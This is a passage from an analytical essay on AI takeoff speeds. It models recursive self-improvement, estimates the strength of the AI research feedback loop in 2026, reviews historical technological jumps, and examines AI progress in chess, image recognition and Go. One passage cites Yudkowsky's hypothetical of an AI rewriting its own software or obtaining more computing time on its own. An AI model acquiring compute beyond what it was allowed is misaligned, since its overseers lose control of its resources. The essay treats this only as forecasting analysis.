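At a constant pace, ten doublings would take ten years. If β is 0.8, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must stop applying before then. Progress slows down if β is 1.4, even though AI does all the research, because improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

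Fully automating research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such an explosion doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each successive improvement takes more work. In the first column of the table, every doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. The tenth doubling therefore takes almost 150 times as much work as the first, but less than a third of the time, because there is so much more AI to do it.

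### Why chips stayed on trend

Computers have helped to design computers for decades. Yudkowsky noted that by 2013 the largest Intel Core i7 processors had more than two billion transistors, and engineers could no longer design them without computers. Yet transistor counts kept doubling at about the usual rate. A gradualist can fairly treat this as a warning against assuming that a trend will change when a technology contributes to its own improvement.

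The model gives a simple explanation, which is that the feedback was only partial. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies effective research effort by 2^s, where s lies between 0 (no help from the technology) and 1 (effort rises in step with it). The number of human researchers also grows, at a rate h. If the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration, A settles into steady growth at the rate

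λh ÷ (β − λs)

With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, a technology that doesn't help its researchers grows 1.25 times as fast as their number. If s is 0.4, it grows 2.5 times as fast, and if s is 0.7, ten times as fast. All three trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart. The line starts to curve upward on its own only when s passes 0.8. Partial feedback therefore makes a trend steeper but leaves it smooth, and nobody can tell from the chart alone how close the technology is to the point where the line would bend.

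The record for chips is consistent with this. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research investment grew exponentially, but computing power grew even faster. Either chips were easy to improve or computers helped improve them, and these totals don't distinguish between the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues report that in semiconductors, a 1% higher level of technology has raised the flow of new improvements by well under 1%, too little for acceleration to sustain itself. Yudkowsky also mentions in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to keep to the schedule the industry expected. In that case, the trend is smooth partly because managers aimed for it.

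The case of chips doesn't refute this view, but it does rule out a crude version in which any feedback is enough to change the trend. Some feedback is common, since even battery researchers use battery-powered laptops. Anyone who makes an exception for AI therefore has to argue that its feedback is strong enough to change the trend.

### What holds the loop back

Some of the research will be hard to hand over to AI. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work on a project and does it ten times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then takes 28% of the time it used to, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. People might still be needed to choose which problems to work on, for instance, if AI lacks what researchers call taste.

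Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, and think this is likely to cause "growth spurts". Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code already achieves half of the best possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up while AI made such gains and slow down once they ran out. AI will tend to find improvements first where a computer can check them with little computation, as with faster code, whereas judging a new neural network design may take a large experiment.

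AI experiments need chips, which a software company can't produce by doing more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold and the number of chips didn't, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, take this objection seriously, along with the fact that training a new model from scratch takes months. They answer that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This would ease the bottleneck, but it wouldn't remove it if researchers also need ever larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt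 to measure how well research labor can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve capability. In an extreme version of this idea, in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training computing power T multiplied by either T or the quality of algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until T rises too. Evidence shows that past algorithmic progress has favored large training runs. But developers were enlarging their training runs during that period, so they had reason to look for algorithms that worked well at that scale. If that explains the pattern, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest it might, developers who were short of chips might find improvements that don't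 need larger runs.

Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, could have little effect outside the laboratory. AI might become very good at making training more efficient while improving only slowly at management or medicine, where feedback is slower and data are scarcer. Progress on the metrics that AI researchers watch would then accelerate without a comparable change in the economy.

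A slower feedback loop, through money, instead strengthens the process. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data to make AI more capable still. This doesn't require AI to do any research, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it is already happening within individual firms. Each cycle takes time, however, because it involves building data centers.

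### Does it have to begin suddenly?

The model so far contains no jump. When s rises gradually past the critical value, the growth rate no longer settles down and keeps climbing instead, but A doesn't jump at that moment.

Yudkowsky has long doubted that AI improving itself could produce steady growth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him writing in 2008 that a self-improving system should either peter out or explode, and that anything in between would take "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". In the model, he is right that growth stays exponential only if β equals λ exactly. But when β is close to λ, growth departs from exponential slowly. If β is within 0.2 of λ, the doubling time changes by no more than a factor of two over five doublings. For AI this could mean several years that look much like ordinary progress, so the range between petering out and exploding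 is wider than he suggested.

The same essay argues that self-improvement implies fast progress but doesn't by itself imply a jump, because weaker AIs would already have been improving themselves more slowly, as Christiano had also said. Predicting a jump requires the further assumption that systems below a certain threshold can't sustain the process at all, while systems just above it can, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

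Christiano denied that there was such a threshold and gave an extreme example. He claimed that GPT-3, given about five person-years of engineering, would improve itself without limit, though much more slowly than human civilization did. He later explained that the engineers would do their work first and then leave the AI alone with computers that never broke down. It would write code, start new training runs, and search for improvements mostly by very expensive trial and error. A billion copies might need billions of years. A model twice the size might need a quarter or half as much computing in total, and a much better one would be quicker still.

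He granted that real computers would fail long before GPT-3 learned to repair them, and that returns might be so poor at GPT-3's level that the claim was false there. Neither concession affects his main point that the important moment comes when AI improves itself faster than people are improving it, and that AI approaches this moment gradually. One commenter found the claim about GPT-3 "really wild", because a system that occasionally has a new idea is far from one that can keep improving itself with increasing returns.

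Christiano argues against a threshold in small steps. Suppose a system slightly smarter than you could reach superintelligence in 20 years. If you can make yourself slightly smarter, you can also reach it in about 20 years. The same reasoning extends to weaker and weaker systems, each a little slower than the last. But it assumes that every system can make itself slightly smarter. A weak enough system may be unable to do so however long it runs, and a threshold is the point where that happens. Nobody can test this directly by running GPT-3 for a billion years.

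So far, AI has entered research gradually, which favors Christiano's view. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology company. Then they used chatbots to produce short snippets, and from 2025 they used coding agents that could write and edit whole files. Each kind of tool did some of the work before the next one did more. There could still be a threshold later, between AI that helps with research and AI that can keep it going alone.

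Even without a threshold, an acceleration can be abrupt if the loop is quick enough. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fermi's reactor, where each fission led to an average of 1.0006 further fissions. The radiation level doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and this gave the team plenty of time to shut the reactor down. If the prompt neutrons alone had been enough to produce the same 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects the AI equivalent of a prompt reaction, in which a system rewrites its own software or obtains more computing time without waiting for a new chip factory.

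Such a process could eventually meet AI Impacts' definition of a jump, but only if it were very fast. If developers publish a new result every three months, progress would have to become about 41 times as fast for a single result to land ten years ahead of trend. A tenfold acceleration would be historic, but each result would gain only two and a quarter years on the old trend, and AI Impacts' researchers would soon draw a new trend line.

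### How strong the loop is in 2026

Public claims about "recursive self-improvement" are hard to compare because people define the term differently. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organization that tests AI models, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human involvement, or for growth faster than exponential. Whether it has begun therefore depends on the definition.

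Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI had already reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its progress would speed up even if developers stopped adding staff and chips. Eth and Davidson had argued in 2025 that this was possible. They took the evidence on how fast research effort improves AI algorithms to suggest that, once AI did the research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could outweigh diminishing returns.

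They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts.

- Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the researchers and chips devoted to the work have also grown about threefold. The return to research is therefore about 1.
- One more point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, this takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if an AI that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.
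- Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If all of this gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth 9%.

Nine is less than fifteen, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Claude would have had to make research more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold over the same period.

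This result is fragile, mostly because of the first part. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still grew threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, which Claude would already have passed. In the other direction, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers whom METR surveyed put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be worth only about 4% per point. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says its authors can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than as evidence of no acceleration.

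An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. That spending rose from almost nothing in February to around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

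Spending shows that researchers find the tools worth using, or that their employer wants them used, but not how much faster the research goes. Output figures are also an imperfect measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of research a line of code represents varies. In a better test, Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This result bears directly on research taste, which many people expect to be the last ability AI acquires, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

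The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a more direct measurement, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or some $2,500, for every 1% gain in speed, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Six AI models then each started from an already highly optimized record and could spend up to $10,000, which would buy a gain of about 4% at the human price. The AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

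Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot can pick the low-hanging fruit, but the supply is limited, and in the contest people had probably picked most of it before the agents arrived. For agents to provide more than a one-time gain, each new generation's reach has to increase by more than the height of the remaining fruit does. *From Grind to Grasp* includes a similar requirement in its definition of recursive self-improvement. The gains have to continue along a whole sequence of systems, rather than stop after one system helps build a better successor.

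Forecasters have mostly treated a large acceleration as possible but unlikely. In a METR study of August 2025, participants estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts may be compatible, since they were made at different times and Clark's AI could exist without a threefold acceleration if β is high or chips are scarce.

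The size of an acceleration would depend on more than the strength of the loop. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also include the initial boost from putting automated researchers to work, the losses from having many of them work in parallel, and the distance to the best possible software. That distance limits the whole process. If software could become only 16 times as efficient, the acceleration would end after four doublings, however strong the loop was.

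The third answer meets Christiano's demand better than an appeal to hidden insights does, because it gives a reason for treating batteries and AI differently that people can check before the outcome is known. It could also be shown wrong fairly soon. If AI takes over a large share of the research while staff and chips keep growing as before, progress should become visibly faster. If progress stays on the old trend, either the feedback loop is weak or AI research is getting harder as fast as AI is getting better at it. Kurzweil had suggested roughly the second explanation for chips.

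## Whether past technological jumps could have been recognised in advance

All three answers to Christiano's demand rely on claims about what causes jumps, and technology has jumped often enough in the past to check some of those claims. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected cases of sudden progress to find out how common they are and whether anything predicts them.

### Thirty-eight trends

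The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for suddenness, such as the cotton gin, rather than picking technologies at random, and they asked the public for more. Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each candidate, they chose metrics on which it might have caused a jump, ending up with 38 trends from about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and deaths from syphilis.

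*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put at least one metric more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contain at least one such jump. The average rate was about 0.001 per trend per year, so someone following 20 similar trends could expect to wait about 50 years for the next large jump.

These rates are loose upper bounds, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and a random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. But they studied some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries. After the study, she thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though still not very common.

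Large jumps account for more progress than their rarity suggests. On average, they supplied about 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Christiano's rough guess for algorithms was 10%. The 16% figure comes from trends in which the researchers suspected jumps, so his guess looks reasonable for technology in general.

### Which trends jumped

Fifteen of the 38 trends changed slope sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. For example, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, anyone who has just seen a jump should expect further fast progress.

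Part of the pattern follows from how the researchers measured jumps. If progress becomes k times as fast and the next data point arrives g years later, that point will be

(k − 1) × g

years ahead of the old trend. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7, which is about 14 times as fast. With one data point a year, that change of slope would produce a 13-year jump by itself. In old records with decades between data points, a much smaller acceleration can look like a jump. The pattern also gives no warning of the jump itself, since the slope changes at the same time.

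A forecaster can know the type of metric beforehand. The researchers used "product features" for useful qualities of a product that aren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Counting jumps of ten years or more, the 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 tracked how well a product did its main job, and they had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

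This is roughly what Christiano's crowded-field principle predicts. A shipping company wants profitable voyages, so it has no reason to build the longest possible ship, and someone who decides to build one anyway may be able to make it much longer than existing ships. But features are also easier to measure than overall value, so jumps in them are easier to find. Grace leaves open whether effort explains the difference.

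Ship size also shows how much the count of jumps depends on the choice of curve. Of the 73 jumps in product features, 19 come from two trends, the tonnage and displacement of Royal Navy ships, which the researchers extended as straight lines or exponentials. Using a hyperbolic curve instead removes all 19 and lowers the average for product features from 4.6 to about 3.4.

The *Great Eastern*'s lead of around 400 years shrinks to 11 or 13 on the same curve for a simple reason. On a hyperbolic trend, size is proportional to

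1 ÷ (T − t)

where t is the present date and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Size doubles whenever the remaining time halves. For ships T fell in the late 1860s, and Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the *Great Eastern*'s designer, launched her in 1858. However large he had made her, she could have been only about a decade early, because by then the curve allowed for a ship of any size.

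The curve makes the *Great Eastern* look almost ordinary by predicting infinitely large ships around 1870. But by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A gradualist who wants to remove a jump by choosing a new curve should also accept that curve's predictions for the following years.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, used a simpler measure in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length of 211 meters until 1899, so he put the jump at about 40 years. Unlike the other two figures, his depends on what happened afterwards, so nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

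### Ten jumps sorted by cause

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes how progress happened from what a forecaster could have predicted. A jump in the data would have surprised someone who knew only the metric's past, but might not have surprised someone who knew about the new technology.

The ten events fall into four groups according to the causes that Grace suggests. A cause is useful for forecasting only if it doesn't also appear in many cases without a large jump, so the table includes some of those cases.

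| Likely cause | Large jumps | Same cause, no large jump |
|---|---|---|
| New physics | Nuclear weapons (1945) | Lasers |
| A newly discovered substance | High-temperature superconductor (1987) | Penicillin |
| A threshold on a second quantity | Atlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), nonstop Atlantic flight (1919), intercontinental missile (1957) | Optical fiber under the Atlantic, first orbit of the Earth |
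| A one-off large project | Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), *Great Eastern* (1858), Paris Gun (1918), George Washington Bridge (1931) | Particle accelerators |

### New physics and new substances

Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Its energy came from the atomic nucleus, a source people had never used before, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak nuclear explosive and improve it over decades.

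Physicists had several years' warning of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons, though no study of gunpowder or TNT would have revealed it. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They underestimated the amount of uranium required, but correctly forecast the jump more than five years ahead. Their memorandum was secret, so outside forecasters couldn't have used it.

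Important discoveries in basic science are a poor warning sign by themselves. Grace counts roughly 70 such discoveries in the twentieth century, and only two led to any of the ten jumps. That is about 3%, although the true share could be higher, because nobody has checked the relevant metrics for most of the others. Lasers, for example, depend on a physical effect that engineers had not used for lighting. They helped the maximum intensity of artificial light grow by an average of 90% a year for decades, but they didn't produce a jump of even ten years' progress.

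Penicillin is also on the list of about 70, but someone who had forecast a jump because the discovery was so important would have been wrong, at least as measured by American syphilis cases and deaths. Syphilis was one of the drug's main early uses, and AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either measure. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had an effective arsenic-based drug, and patients who completed that treatment seem to have done about as well. Penicillin's great advantage was that it was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably finished the course.

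The history of superconductors is a reason for caution about forecasts based on theory. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. The first one, found in 1911, worked only up to 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature rose slowly until 1986, when researchers discovered a ceramic that worked at about 35 degrees. The next year a related ceramic reached 93. At the old rate of 0.41 degrees a year, this second step would have taken 141 years instead of one.

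A Nobel Prize-winning theory of superconductivity was published in 1957, and physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. People who reasoned from the mechanism were therefore more certain than anyone else that no such jump was coming. Gradualists accuse Yudkowsky of the opposite mistake, wrongly predicting a jump, but both mistakes would come from applying a theory to cases it doesn't cover. The 1986 ceramic showed specialists that the old limit didn't hold about a year before the jump.

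### A threshold on a second quantity

The most predictable of the ten jumps were the four in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Before each one, a new technology was already much faster than ships or planes but couldn't yet cross the whole ocean.

By the 1850s, telegraphs had been sending messages across land for years, but messages between London and New York still took more than a week by ship. In 1858 a company laid a working cable, which failed after about a month. Sending 98 words took 16 hours, so ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, but for short messages the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Anyone who had read about the repeated attempts to lay a cable could have predicted the jump, but not when it would happen.

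Airplanes followed the same pattern. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. While engineers extended the range of airplanes toward the roughly 1,600 miles needed for a crossing, airplanes also kept getting faster. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner, and 16 years of progress in airplanes showed up in the record for crossing speed all at once. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for a transatlantic flight before the First World War, so people clearly expected one.

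The missile is the clearest case, because physics fixes how fast a missile must travel to cover a given distance. An intercontinental ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the most efficient launch angle is 45 degrees, and the horizontal speed needed to travel a distance R is

√(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometers, this gives some 3,570 meters per second, or 6,900 knots.

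Suppose a forecaster had made this calculation in 1945. The fastest plane that could carry a weapon across the ocean averaged 288 knots. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 320 kilometers, which implies a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots by the same formula. Rockets were already much faster than planes, but they needed about eight times the range to cross the Atlantic. The first missile to do so would raise the speed record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic to at least 24 times its 1945 level, because a slower missile would fall into the sea.

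The forecaster didn't need to know the date to expect a jump. The speed record for planes had lately been rising by about 18 knots a year. At that rate planes would have taken about 367 years to reach 6,900 knots, so a missile would have been over 300 years early whether it arrived in 1957 or 2000. The actual missile, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged about 10,000 knots:

(10,000 − 288) ÷ 18 − 12 ≈ 530

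AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* rounds the jump to 500 years. It also points out that a missile slow enough to avoid a hundred-year jump would have traveled less than 300 kilometers.

The size of the jump depends on fitting a straight line to the plane record, which contained too few flights to establish that the trend was linear. An exponential fitted to the same points would have predicted planes at 10,000 knots by about 1985, making the R-7 only about 28 years early. The forecaster would still have been right to expect a jump of more than ten years, as long as missiles crossed the ocean before about 1970.

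According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, American air force leaders of the 1940s recognised the ballistic missile's potential but expected airplanes to carry out long-range bombing for another ten years. The R-7 first flew successfully in August 1957, so this was a decent forecast. They also saw the missile as a threat to manned bombers, which may have made them slower to pursue it.

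These cases suggest a rule that a forecaster can apply in advance. A jump is likely when a new technology is far ahead on the main metric, or gaining quickly, but isn't yet counted on it because some second quantity is too low. The forecaster has to name that quantity and the level it must reach, then track it. The rule is consistent with gradualism about rockets, whose speed and range both rose step by step. It predicts a jump only on the broader metric on which rockets were about to be counted.

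This reasoning has also produced false alarms. In 1957 a forecaster could have applied it to passenger travel, but nobody yet sells rocket flights from London to New York, because they would also have to meet thresholds for safety and cost. Optical fiber, too, had to become practical across an ocean before it could replace undersea copper cable, yet the total capacity of Atlantic cables rose without jumping ten years ahead of its trend. Copper cables had been improving quickly, so fiber had less of a lead when it took over.

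Records for the fastest trip around the world provide another check. Sempere estimates that an airplane's record in 1931 was a jump of 11 years if progress is measured in days saved, or 40 years if it is measured in proportional reductions in time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was a jump of only 1 year on the first measure and 27.5 on the second. His spacecraft was much faster than any plane, but planes had been cutting the record so rapidly that even a spacecraft didn't put it a century ahead. The second threshold can show a forecaster when to expect a break, but a large jump also requires that the old technology was improving slowly.

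### Projects that somebody decided to build

In the remaining four cases, somebody with enough money or power wanted something much bigger than usual. The tallest structures had grown from 5 meters to 13 over about seven thousand years before the Egyptians built the 62.5-meter Pyramid of Djoser. Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* largely because he thought it was a good idea. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years, but was later used to lay the Atlantic cable of 1866. The George Washington Bridge, which had nearly twice the span of any earlier bridge, relied on a new theory that let engineers make its deck unusually thin. It also connected New York City with New Jersey, where a long bridge was worth more than almost anywhere else.

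The Paris Gun was probably possible well before 1918. Grace suggests that nobody had thought one worth having, because it fired a small payload inaccurately and soon wore out its barrel. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, and for that, range mattered more than these drawbacks. If this is right, the jump in range came mostly from a change in what people wanted rather than a sudden improvement in technology.

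Forecasters can't predict decisions like these from trends, but they sometimes can from construction plans. The *Great Eastern* took about four years to build, in public view on the Thames. But a forecaster who trusted every plan would have predicted too many jumps. In 1956, the architect Frank Lloyd Wright proposed a mile-high skyscraper for Chicago that nobody has built.

High spending doesn't guarantee a jump either. Particle accelerators are among the most expensive scientific instruments, and AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more on any of three measures of their performance. Physicists built each one to reach higher energies than the last, so they had already been spending money on what the metric measured. The same may apply to AI. In a 2020 discussion of these findings, one participant estimated that even a secret trillion-dollar project would put AI less than four years ahead,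 because spending on the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year.

### Weak first versions

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and then improves very quickly. Korzekwa also observes that lesser-known advances precede many of the famous ones. He hadn't rigorously checked how widely these patterns hold, but the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks, and the Wright Flyer both fit.

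If the patterns are reliable, forecasters should watch for technologies that barely work but are improving fast. This would have helped them anticipate flight across oceans and missiles, but not the atomic bomb, whose first version could destroy a city, or the *Great Eastern*, which was mostly a larger version of existing ships.

A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers whether AI might resemble large ships and buildings more than lasers or nuclear weapons. Building heights did not closely follow what engineers could have built, so a much taller building could appear whenever somebody wanted one. The commenter doubts that dangerous AI will arrive this way, because its abilities are worth far more than a tall building and developers have stronger reasons to use them as soon as they can. But penicillin was also valuable, and it went largely unused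 for about a decade after its discovery.

Whether a jump can be recognised in advance also depends on who can see the earlier progress. Another commenter complained that, with enough hindsight and enough archives, one can make almost anything look continuous, and asked whether large ships had improved continuously from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had watched their ships grow for generations, but people who first saw one offshore had no such warning. Similarly, smooth progress inside an AI company gives outsiders no warning unless the company publishes its results.

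### Fifty technologies from a list

AI Impacts could not estimate how often ordinary technologies jump, because it had picked unusual ones. Sempere instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which included condoms, roller coasters and portable gas stoves. The list's editors presumably hadn't chosen entries with jumps in mind. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had probably made a sudden advance at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't.

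Sempere rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the sample. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, automobiles, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that careful investigation would confirm a third of these, so he reduced the figure to 4 in 50, or 8%. He also warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many.

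A researcher on the study of 38 trends replied that they had investigated eight of the same technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as definite big jumps, and had found large, clear jumps in three. That would support a share slightly above Sempere's one third. But the researcher added that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so a jump somewhere in the field is weak evidence of how often a single technology jumps.

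Shah examined the 12 big jumps one at a time. He readily accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing, and thought rockets and aluminum probably belonged on the list. He rejected several of the others or considered them irrelevant to AI:

- If the jump in petroleum was in the amount people used, it showed only that they had switched to a better fuel. What mattered was whether they could suddenly heat their homes or travel much better.
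- Radar improved very fast during the Second World War because governments put far more work into it, which a gradualist would expect.
- Few people had been trying to speed up the production of automobiles before Henry Ford did, since automobiles had only just become commercially viable.
- The MOSFET was slower and less reliable than the existing type of transistor at first, and its advantages took years of work to appear.
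- Aviation went from no flight to some flight, and the first airplane had little effect on anything people cared about.

AI Impacts makes a similar point about aviation, since any metric that starts at zero has to leave zero once. The objections about petroleum and the MOSFET are convincing. But Shah admitted that he knew very little about most of these fields, and he gives several different reasons for excluding a jump. A critic could fairly ask him to state them all before looking at the list, since Yudkowsky made exactly this complaint about Heady occasions.

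Shah was nevertheless willing to accept 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. His more important objection was that the argument about AGI concerns a jump at one particular point, when AI first becomes about as capable as people. If a field's history lasts a century and its jump is equally likely to come in any year, the chance of a jump in a given five-year period is 24% × 5 ÷ 100, or 1.2%. Shah's starting figure of 5% for a jump when AGI arrives is about four times that. He said he would go well below 5% if he ignored the possibility that his whole way of thinking about the question was wrong. His reasons included the amount of research that had already gone into AI and the lack of anything like the new physics behind the bomb.

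The weakest assumption here is that a jump is equally likely in every year. Four of the ten large jumps came when a new technology could first do the whole job of an older one, and the first AGI would fit that description. AI might spend years doing parts of scientific research much faster than people while still needing them for the rest, and then become able to do without them. To forecast a jump on this basis, someone would have to identify the missing ability and measure how quickly AI is acquiring it, as a rocket engineer in 1945 could have done with rocket range.

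## Whether AI itself has advanced smoothly or in jumps

Ships, rockets and superconductors are only indirect evidence about AI, which now has a record of its own. Most of that record covers narrow skills such as board games. Both sides used it as evidence in 2021, and it has grown a good deal since.

### Chess, photographs and Go

Some people long took chess-playing as a sign of general intelligence, and good records of it go back decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Elo ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. Progress was regular apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, and no jump came near ten years. The association tests programs on ordinary computers, though, so its list leaves out Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.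 Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the chess trend had steepened a bit for Deep Blue and again for DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong opinion and couldn't remember anyone reporting a break in the trend.

AlexNet, the neural network that Christiano compared to the Wright Flyer, looks much more like a jump. The winner of the annual ImageNet contest mislabeled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. In 2012 AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%. That improvement of 9.4 points was about four years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts therefore found no ten-year jump, but it had only one yearly change from which to estimate the earlier trend.

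To come ten years early, it would have needed eleven years of progress at once:

25.8 − 11 × 2.4 = −0.6

No program could have produced a ten-year jump on this scale, because it would have had to mislabel fewer than zero images. AI Impacts also checked the logarithm of the error rate, which has no lower limit, and found no ten-year jump there either.

Go is the disputed case. In the September 2021 chat with colleagues, Christiano first argued that AlphaGo was hardly ahead of schedule. Go players measure strength in stones, roughly the head start that makes a game even. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and AlphaGo's first version was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, so it reached the level of top professionals about when expected from that trend. But DeepMind's later program, AlphaZero, was about eight stones stronger still. After allowing for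 its better hardware, Christiano estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky distrusted the stones. The obvious measure was Elo, he said, and somebody might have searched through the past for a metric that made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, five years earlier:

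3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11

He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine years. His final guess was ten years, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

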